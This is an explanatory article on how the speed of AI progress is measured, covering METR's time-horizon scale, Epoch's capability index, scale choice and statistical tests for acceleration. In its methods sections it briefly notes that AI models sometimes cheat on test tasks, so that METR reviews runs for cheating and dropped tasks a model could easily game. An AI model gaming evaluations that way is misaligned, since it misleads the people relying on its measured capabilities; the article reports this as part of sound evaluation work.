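# The speed of AI progress as an early indicator of new capabilities

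## What does it mean to watch the speed of AI progress instead of its level?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) release new models every few months and publish test results with each one. These results show what the best AI systems can do today. Governments, investors and the companies also need some idea of what next year's systems will do and how long they have to prepare. One way to estimate this is to track how fast the results are improving and whether that speed has changed. If AI has started to improve faster, the change might be visible in the data before the resulting capabilities appear.

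Watching the speed of AI progress became common only recently. For years companies tracked progress by giving their models batteries of exams, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), but by April 2026 AI researchers and Wall Street investors were poring over a single chart of how quickly the models improve. The chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for 11 weeks. One of its main findings was that Anthropic's scores had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*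 (2026) reported.

### Level, rate and acceleration

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A system's score measures its capability level, meaning what it can do at a given date, and the best score any system has reached so far is the frontier. The rate of progress is how fast the frontier rises.

METR's scale, for example, measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November of that year, at 320 minutes. The time horizon therefore doubled about 2.4 times in nine months, or roughly once every 3.7 months. The rate of progress is usually expressed as this doubling time.

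Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the unit used to measure it. A time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every seven months gains one hour in the first seven months, two in the next seven and four in the seven after that. Its growth speeds up when measured in hours but stays constant when measured in doublings. Here, acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter. Whether doublings are the right unit is disputed. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that any claim about speed needs a scale on which every step is the same size, like the Celsius scale for heat, and that AI capability has no such scale.

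A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. A saturated benchmark is a bad guide to speed as well as to level, because scores stop rising when there is no room left above them, which looks like a slowdown on a chart. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores are not on the same scale as the old ones, so there is no long record from which to measure a rate. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) credits METR with a way around this, which is to put tasks from easy and hard tests on one scale according to how long they take humans.

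### What it is worth to know the rate

Suppose a model can handle one-hour tasks, and somebody is worried about models that can handle 160-hour tasks, or about a month of work. This is close to a real case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in early 2025, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, projected when models would handle month-long software tasks.

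Going from 1 hour to 160 hours takes log₂(160) ≈ 7.3 doublings, which is about 51 months at seven months per doubling and 29 months at four. Both speeds come from METR's January 2026 update, which gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (METR rounds this to seven months) and 131 days for models since 2023.

| Months from the start | Starts at 1 hour, doubles every 7 months | Starts at 2 hours, doubles every 7 months | Starts at 1 hour, doubles every 4 months |
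| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 4 | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 11 hours | 22 hours | 64 hours |
| Reaches 160 hours | month 51 | month 44 | month 29 |

The middle column shows that a head start helps only a little. A model that starts at two hours instead of one is one doubling ahead, so it reaches the same level just seven months sooner. The faster-improving model passes it in the tenth month.

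A planner who sets an alarm at some level, say 40 hours, still needs to know the rate to tell how much time the alarm leaves. Two doublings remain at that point, which would take 14 months at the slower rate and eight at the faster one.

At month 4 in the table, the two paths are too close to tell apart. The two models that started at one hour have reached 1.5 hours and 2 hours, and METR's error range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone ran from 32 to 106 minutes. By month 12 the gap is 3.3 hours against 8, which results from several models together might establish, and 17 months remain on the faster path.

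In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long-run rate of progress implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress looked as though it might be faster, Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at around 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and expected more than 100 hours by December.

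Whether the recent rate would have given a better forecast depends on which estimate of it one uses. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a doubling time of 131 days gives a time horizon of about 45 hours at the end of 2026. But METR published the 131-day estimate two weeks after Cotra's forecast. Its previous estimate for the same period was 165 days, which gives about 26 hours, hardly more than Cotra's guess.

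### A rate is calculated from levels

No AI model changed in those two weeks. METR had enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and rescored 14 models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5, from August 2025, rose by 55%. Lower early points and higher late points made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it considers the new test an improvement.

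The episode follows from the definition of a rate, which is the difference between two levels divided by the time between them. A faster rate can appear in the data only after someone has built and tested a better model, so the first model to break a trend cannot be forecast from that trend. The new rate can be used to forecast only later models, and only if it lasts.

The encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* sorts economic statistics by when they turn relative to the peaks and troughs of the business cycle. Leading indicators generally turn before the economy does, coincident indicators at about the same time, and lagging indicators afterwards. In *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Fell in March* (2025), The Conference Board, which publishes the US indexes, describes its coincident index as an indication of the current state of the economy. A capability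 level is coincident in the same sense. The rate of progress is a leading indicator for later models, but at best a coincident one for the model that raised it. It usually lags that model because testing takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a testing time of at least one to two weeks per model, and METR skips some releases altogether.

The American leading index draws on things like new orders and credit conditions, and firms generally take orders before they make the goods. The rate of AI progress doesn't precede the scores in this way, because it is a summary of them. Sarma and colleagues point to a measure closer to the cause, the degree to which AI systems speed up AI research, which they consider the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. Even a measure with good reasons to lead can give a false alarm. In 2023 the American index had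 been falling for nearly a year and a half, and The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* forecast a brief, mild contraction, but the US economy kept growing through 2024.

Subtracting one level from another to get the speed also magnifies the error. METR's update puts GPT-5 at 214 minutes, with a range of 117 to 480, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, with a range of 170 to 729. Each level is uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction, which is imprecise but still informative. The increase between them is 0.58 of a doubling in about three and a half months, which implies a doubling time of about six months. If the two errors are independent, the range for that change runs from a loss of 0.9 doublings to a gain of 2, so we can't be sure from these two measurements on their own that the frontier rose.

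This overstates the problem somewhat. METR gave both models largely the same tasks, so if the tasks happen to suit AI, both scores go up and part of the error cancels. Using more models also helps. The 131-day figure, which comes from a line fitted to frontier models since 2023, has a range of only 107 to 161 days. But a line fitted to three years of models is slow to reflect a change in speed over the last three months. An estimate of acceleration also compares two rates, so it is subject to the errors in both.

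Saturation makes this worst for the newest models, which matter most for measuring the current speed. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that, with a range that wide, the apparent acceleration could have been real or a statistical artifact. Cotra responded by looking at the tasks themselves. The test contained 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That is good evidence of a high level of capability, but much weaker evidence about the rate of progress. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that longer tests have not removed the difficulty. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting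 harder to measure".

### Before anyone outside knows

A capability can exist for some time before people recognise it. Sarma and colleagues consider it to exist once the first system has it, and that system is probably inside the company that built it. METR's investigation found three such systems at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October 2026. All three were better than any model the public had seen, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that develops its own successors.

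Outsiders can measure only what companies have shown, which affects their estimates of the rate of progress as well as its level. With only public models on the chart, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old speed. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this reading was valid until the internal models were added.

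Another reason for the delay, besides secrecy, is that a model may be able to do things nobody has tested. Cotra mentions AI agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months, when the best measured time horizon was 12 hours. Unlike METR's tasks, those projects had unusually exact specifications.

### Scores, releases and effects

The claim that faster progress predicts new capabilities may mean that test scores will rise sooner, that companies will release better products sooner, or that AI will change the world sooner. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability's existence, its deployment and its effects on society. In their example, a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both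 be right.

The claim about scores stays closest to the data. It assumes that the trend continues and that the test still measures something. An observer in 2013 could have extended the line for speech recognition by two years, as *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* notes, but had no way to foresee that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. The rate can also change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new speed of progress. The same measured rate is compatible with AI's help growing just fast enough to maintain that speed, or growing faster, so that the acceleration compounds. In the second case, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

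Release dates depend on companies' decisions as well as on models' capabilities. A company may hold a model back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons, and competition can lead companies to release models close together. Sarma and colleagues count four leading developers that released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025. Someone following the trend in scores might have expected such models around then, but could hardly have predicted the month.

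Test scores are least informative about AI's effects in the world. By 2018, language models beat humans on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, because its tasks come mainly from software and related fields and have clear criteria for success, and the human times are those of people new to the project. History is a poor guide to how long these effects will take. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Some recent evidence suggests that progress is slower in practice than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October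 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

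## How is the speed measured, and does the choice of scale decide the answer?

Most claims about the speed of AI progress rest on either METR's time horizon, which is the better-known scale, or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. The frontier of the time horizon curves steeply upwards when plotted in hours, while the frontier of the ECI is close to a straight line. Progress therefore appears to be accelerating on the first scale but steady on the second. The charts cover many of the same models, so the difference must come from how the scales work.

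### How the ECI joins benchmarks

No single benchmark covers a long stretch of AI history. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday language understanding. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by assuming that every score depends on the model's ability, the benchmark's difficulty and the benchmark's slope:

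score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, two units better 88%, and one unit worse 27%. On a benchmark with a high slope, the tasks are all similarly difficult, so a small gain in ability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most.

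Researchers see only the scores and have to infer the other numbers from them. They can do this as long as some models have scores on more than one benchmark. Suppose four models come out six months apart, and the old benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1.

| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Second | 73% | 5% | 1 |
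| Third | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Fourth | not tested | 88% | 3.5 |

The old benchmark gives the first three models' abilities directly. The second and third models also link the two tests, because they took both. Their scores of 5% and 27% on the new benchmark correspond to −3 and −1 on the logistic curve. Their abilities differ by one unit and their positions on the curve differ by two, so the slope is 2. The third model is therefore half a unit below the new benchmark's difficulty, which must be 2.5. The fourth model's score of 88% corresponds to +2 on the curve, which is one unit of ability above 2.5, so its ability is 3.5. On the old benchmark it would have scored about 97%, and its large improvement over the third model would have added only nine percentage points.

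The example also shows that a small change in one benchmark score can remove an apparent acceleration. The frontier rises by 1, 1 and then 1.5 units, so it seems to speed up. But if the second model had scored 2% on the new benchmark instead of 5%, the slope would be 2.9, the difficulty 2.3 and the fourth model's ability 3.0. The frontier would then rise by one unit each time.

Real data has more overlap to average over, but the 1,324 scores that Ho and colleagues used, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. No set of abilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces every score, so they choose the values that give the smallest squared errors, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Most models still score near zero on the newest and hardest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how hard these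 benchmarks are.

The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit. Predicted scores stay the same if ten is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which gives GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. The public index uses larger numbers, and GPT-5 scores 150 on it. This change of scale is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it doesn't affect whether progress is twice as fast as before. Anthropic can therefore use its own version, the AECI, for its unreleased models and still calculate such ratios.

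The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5, from early 2025, and GPT-5.

### Task length as a scale

METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. The original test combined three sets of tasks. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* describes one as 66 single steps of software work that each take one to 30 seconds, and another, RE-Bench, as problems on which most experts make progress when given eight hours.

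An AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

probability of success = σ(slope × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon. This is the ECI's formula again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

A model with a time horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length has a 50% chance of succeeding on a two-hour task, 77% on a half-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon, the point where the curve crosses 80%, is 2.3 doublings below two hours, or about 24 minutes. Results on individual tasks follow the curve less closely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on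 the rest.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, responded to the alarm in May 2026 over METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He objects that METR's chart covers only software tasks. He also thinks the 50% threshold makes it misleading, because a model that fails half the time isn't reliable, and he considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI. The threshold objection is right about the level of capability, since requiring 80% success cuts the horizon in the example to a fifth, but it has much less force as a point about speed. If the slope of the curve is the same for each model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two double equally fast. METR finds that the two trends are very similar.

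METR expects the same at higher thresholds but has not measured it. Measuring a 99% time horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and if just one task in a hundred were faulty, it would account for all of the 1% of failures allowed. As Marcus has complained, nobody has data at 95% or 99% yet.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for basing its human times on a very small and biased sample of people. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires are new to each project. If all the times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the doubling time doesn't change. If the factor grows with task length, progress looks faster than it is. Suppose the recorded time is proportional to the true time raised to the power 1.2. Every true doubling then counts as 1.2 doublings, and a true doubling time of five months looks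 like 4.2 months.

This is a real possibility because METR has not timed people on most of the long tasks. Version 1.1 of its test, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the others. The revision added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The additional long tasks lowered the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. METR also switched to different testing software, but it ran several models on both systems and found that the switch accounted for little of the change in its estimates.

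### The same models, speeding up and slowing down

Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's results for models that appear on both scales. Ability turned out to be roughly proportional to the logarithm of the time horizon, apart from a constant:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

At 0.55 units a year, this formula gives a doubling time of about four months. Applying it to three OpenAI reasoning models, released about four months apart, shows how the conversion affects the shape of a trend.

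| Model | Release | Ability | Converted to a time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 108 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

Ability rose by 0.23 and then by 0.14, so progress slowed on that scale. The time horizons in the last column are the same ability scores converted to minutes, yet they show progress speeding up, with a gain of 62 minutes followed by one of 73.

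This can happen with any scale. Let x(t) be a model's score at time t, and let y = f(x) be a new label for the score, where f always increases, so that better models still get higher numbers. Then

y″ = f″(x) · (x′)² + f′(x) · x″

If a score x rises in a straight line over time, x″ is zero. Rescaling it with an increasing function f produces a new score that accelerates if f bends upwards and decelerates if f bends downwards. The right choice of f will also straighten any rising curve. Taking the logarithm of the time horizon removes most of the disagreement between the two famous charts, because a constant doubling time then becomes a straight line, which is also what the ECI shows.

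Lewis argues that nothing settles whether the logarithm is the right choice. The ECI's units come from the logistic curve, whose formula makes the step from 27% to 50% equal to the step from 50% to 73% on every benchmark. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If one assumes only that better models score higher, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

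Lewis thinks that measuring progress in hours leads to absurd conclusions, though hours look like a more natural unit. METR's estimates, as Lewis quotes them, are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months later. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may arise because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. A steady rise in AI ability would then appear as exponential growth in hours. However, employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI system that can do tasks twice as long may be worth roughly twice as much, whether or not it is twice as intelligent.

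Some facts about speed don't depend on the scale. Changing the scale without changing the order of the models doesn't affect when a model first reached a given level, so it doesn't affect how long the frontier took to get from one level to another. If one developer went from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's in half the time another needed, it was faster on every scale that keeps the models in the same order.

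A sudden change of speed also remains visible after most relabellings. If the slope of x doubles on a certain day, the slope of y doubles that day too, because the formula multiplies the slopes just before and just after by the same f′(x). A smooth relabelling can make steady progress look like gradual acceleration, but it can't create a sharp bend.

The choice of scale can decide the answer if the scale has a bend, a point where the same improvement in a model starts to change the score by a different amount. Lewis finds a possible bend in METR's test, where the tasks go from a few seconds long to longer. A long task is a chain of short steps, and a model has to get all of them right. With 20 steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the success rate for the whole task from 36% to 67%. The same improvement therefore raises the score more once a model has reached the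 long tasks. Models reached that point in 2024, when the time horizon began to grow faster.

The ECI's trend also bent upwards in 2024. Epoch AI found the change in several of the four measures it examined and links it to the arrival of reasoning models. Lewis points out that researchers introduced many mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks at about the same time. Their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. If the new tests suit the new models, both scales could bend for that reason, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. The ECI's slope parameter is meant to correct for benchmarks that separate models more sharply, and the correction fails only if the benchmarks' curves differ in shape as well as steepness.

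### Can predictions show which scale is right?

Another way to judge a scale is by whether it predicts anything, and the ECI does fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion formula on about 60% of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest. The ability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. Someone who knows a model's ECI can therefore make a reasonable guess at its time horizon without running METR's tests.

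This is good evidence that the index ranks models sensibly, but little evidence of whether its units are equal. If Epoch AI published the cube of every ability score, the conversion formula would need to take the cube root first, and its predictions would be exactly as accurate. Lewis also calculates a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks on the index, so a list of models from worst to best, without scores, would probably have predicted other test results nearly as well.

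Predictions over time are a better test, because the simplest forecast extends a straight line, and progress follows a straight line on only some scales. In 2025 METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for the time horizons of models from 2019 to March of that year, and the exponential fitted much better. This supports using the logarithm of the time horizon as a practical unit. Acceleration can then be defined, without any true measure of intelligence, as a shortening of the doubling time after years of stability. When that happens, forecasts that assume the earlier doubling time will be too low, though a change in the tasks could still be the cause of the shortening.

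The harder problem is that the scales sometimes disagree even after conversion. Marcus notes that Mythos Preview, whose result on METR's chart alarmed many people, was close to the existing trend on the ECI in a graph by Naam. The ECI tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, so a difference in units can't explain this. Either Mythos was better at software than at other things, or one of the measurements was off.

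Uneven ability of this kind is common. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in the autumn of 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes, and so does the overall speed of progress if one skill is improving faster than another.

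OpenAI proposed a very different scale in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before any further training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little improvement over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and then a huge improvement to GPT-6.2. On METR's scale, the frontier rose from four minutes to several hours over those same three years.

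Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. This makes it a poor measure of overall capability, but it may help explain changes in speed, because it separates gains in the first stage from later ones. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

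### When the tasks run out

METR can measure a model's time horizon only with tasks that the model fails. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at about 16 hours in May 2026, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

The logistic curve shows why. Suppose two models with horizons of 32 and 64 hours, one doubling apart, each attempt 31 tasks of 16 hours. With the slope from the earlier example, the first model would solve about 20 tasks and the second about 24, but luck alone would typically move either count by two or three. A test with 64-hour tasks would separate the models far better, but someone would first have to find out how long those tasks take a person.

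At the ceiling of the scale, a measured rate is little more than a lower limit. The increase from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to 16 for Mythos Preview is only 0.4 of a doubling, but it would be 1.7 doublings if Mythos could really handle 40-hour tasks. Acceleration could therefore go unnoticed when people most want to know about it. The error can also go in the other direction, since the wide range for Opus 4.6 extends well below 12 hours.

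Marcus has a partial answer to this, which is that the same tasks can still measure progress well if the threshold is 80% success. With the slope used above, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, and METR has many tasks both shorter and longer than that. The 80% horizon could therefore remain a usable measure of speed for about two doublings after the 50% horizon has become useless, or eight or nine months at the rate METR estimated for the period since 2023.

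The ECI has no fixed ceiling, since Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks. Placing a new benchmark on the scale is difficult, because its position depends on a few models with scores close to zero.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues kept the same basic method but tried to raise the ceiling in METR's update of 20 November 2026, which covers public models and the abilities that matter for AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some of the new tasks would, by METR's estimate, take people far longer than anything in the original test. AI capabilities continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. The update also includes an index called MCI, with its own modelling method. As with the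 ECI, the units of any index produced by a statistical model depend on the curve its makers chose.

Other new tasks call for judgement. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results.

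There has still been progress. METR rated the test designs of models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably somewhat below what METR's staff would use in their own work. The ratings rank the models but have no units, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them or tell whether the improvement was faster than the year before. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

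## How is a real change of speed told apart from noise?

Even on a scale that everyone accepts, the frontier doesn't rise evenly. It moves only when a company releases a better model, and any one model can beat the trend or fall short of it. The tests also add errors. Three or four good releases in a row can therefore look like acceleration when the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed.

Researchers have closely studied one possible trend break, an apparent speed-up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reports strong evidence of it on three of four measures. The report came out 19 to 24 months after the change, depending on which date is used for the change.

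### How much a few new models can show

Suppose the frontier on the ECI has been rising by 8 points a year and suddenly speeds up to 15, roughly what Epoch AI thinks happened in 2024. Suppose also that a new frontier model appears every two months. The first model after the change should be 1.2 points above the old trend line, the second 2.3 points and the third, after six months, 3.5 points. Whether anyone can see this depends on the scatter, which is how far models typically fall from the trend for reasons unrelated to its speed.

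The best estimate of the extra speed uses all three models and gives the later ones more weight, because their gap has had longer to grow. Its standard error, the typical size of the mistake in it, is

standard error = scatter / √(t₁² + t₂² + t₃²)

where each t is the time in years from the break to a model's release. Here the square root comes to 0.62. If models scatter by 1.5 points, the standard error is 2.4 points a year, and the true change of 7 points a year is 2.9 standard errors. If they scatter by 2.5 points, it is only 1.7. By convention, researchers start to take a change seriously at about two standard errors, which chance alone exceeds about 5% of the time. The same speed-up would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

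Both cases are close to what is observed. Frontier models scattered by about 2.0 points around Epoch AI's trend lines before reasoning models appeared, and by about 1.2 points since, based on trend lines fitted to data from September 2026.

The calculation is too optimistic, however, because it assumes the observer knows the old line exactly. The old line has to be estimated from earlier models, which scatter too. If the estimate uses two years of earlier models, also one every two months, the signal after six months drops from 2.9 standard errors to 2.0.

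| Months since the break | Old line known, scatter 1.5 | Old line estimated, scatter 1.5 | Old line estimated, scatter 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 |

All these figures also hold only if the observer knows when the break happened. People usually pick the date after looking at the chart, choosing the one that makes the change look largest. With five independent dates to choose from, the probability that at least one would pass two standard errors by chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. To bring it back to 5%, the observer would need a threshold of about 2.6 standard errors. In the table, that means waiting eight months instead of six when the scatter is small, and 14 months instead of ten when it is large. Real candidate dates aren't independent, since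 neighbouring ones share most of their data, but there are usually far more than five.

The size of the change is also harder to estimate when its date is unknown. A speed-up of 10.5 points a year that began two months later would still put the third model 3.5 points above the old line. The other two models' scores would differ from those in the original example by 1.2 and 0.6 points, less than the scatter.

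### Letting the curves predict

A bent line always fits past scores at least as well as a straight one, because it can follow the noise. So in its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

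| Curve | Score at time t | What it assumes about speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | a + bt | Never changes |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for all others | Can jump and change when reasoning models arrive |
| Piecewise line | A straight line or a line with one bend | Changes once at most, at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises ever more gently |
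| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·eᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite on a fixed date |

For the ECI, Epoch AI tested the eight curves with expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted them to the models up to June 2024 and checked their predictions against later models. Then it added one more observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months, which is long enough to count as forecasting but short enough to leave plenty of predictions to check.

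The answer could still depend on which models count as the frontier, so Epoch AI prepared four versions of each dataset. One contained only models that set a record on release, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third recorded the best score available on each day. The fourth replaced the flat stretches between records with sloping lines. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

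The ranking of curves could also depend on one model's lucky result. To check this, Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out each observation in turn, or each block of 10% of the days in the daily versions. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined it in a set of best performers. With 20 observations or fewer, a curve can qualify by beating the winner in a single trial, so the threshold is low. Epoch AI describes the method as approximate and doesn't treat it as a formal statistical test.

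On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress since 2023 sped up rather than following a single straight line. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best across the three measures, showing a one-off jump in scores when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

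The winning curve benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models from the rest after they had turned out to matter. Epoch AI also concedes that the division isn't clean, because companies began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning over the same few months. But on each of the three measures, several accelerating curves that ignore the division also predicted well, so the case for acceleration doesn't depend on it.

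Because several curves did well, the study can't establish what kind of acceleration this was. For example, two curves might both be rising by 14 points a year today, but one stays at that rate while the other's rate increases by 4 points a year every year. They differ by only half a point after six months, which is well within the scatter, and by 8 points after two years. A six-month test can therefore show that the old line has failed, but it is too short to show whether progress changed speed once or is still accelerating.

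WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also converted the benchmark's results from June 2023 to February 2026 into task lengths and found that one curve fitted them remarkably well. This finding doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's, because both use the same benchmark, and the analysis has no ground truth to check its human times against.

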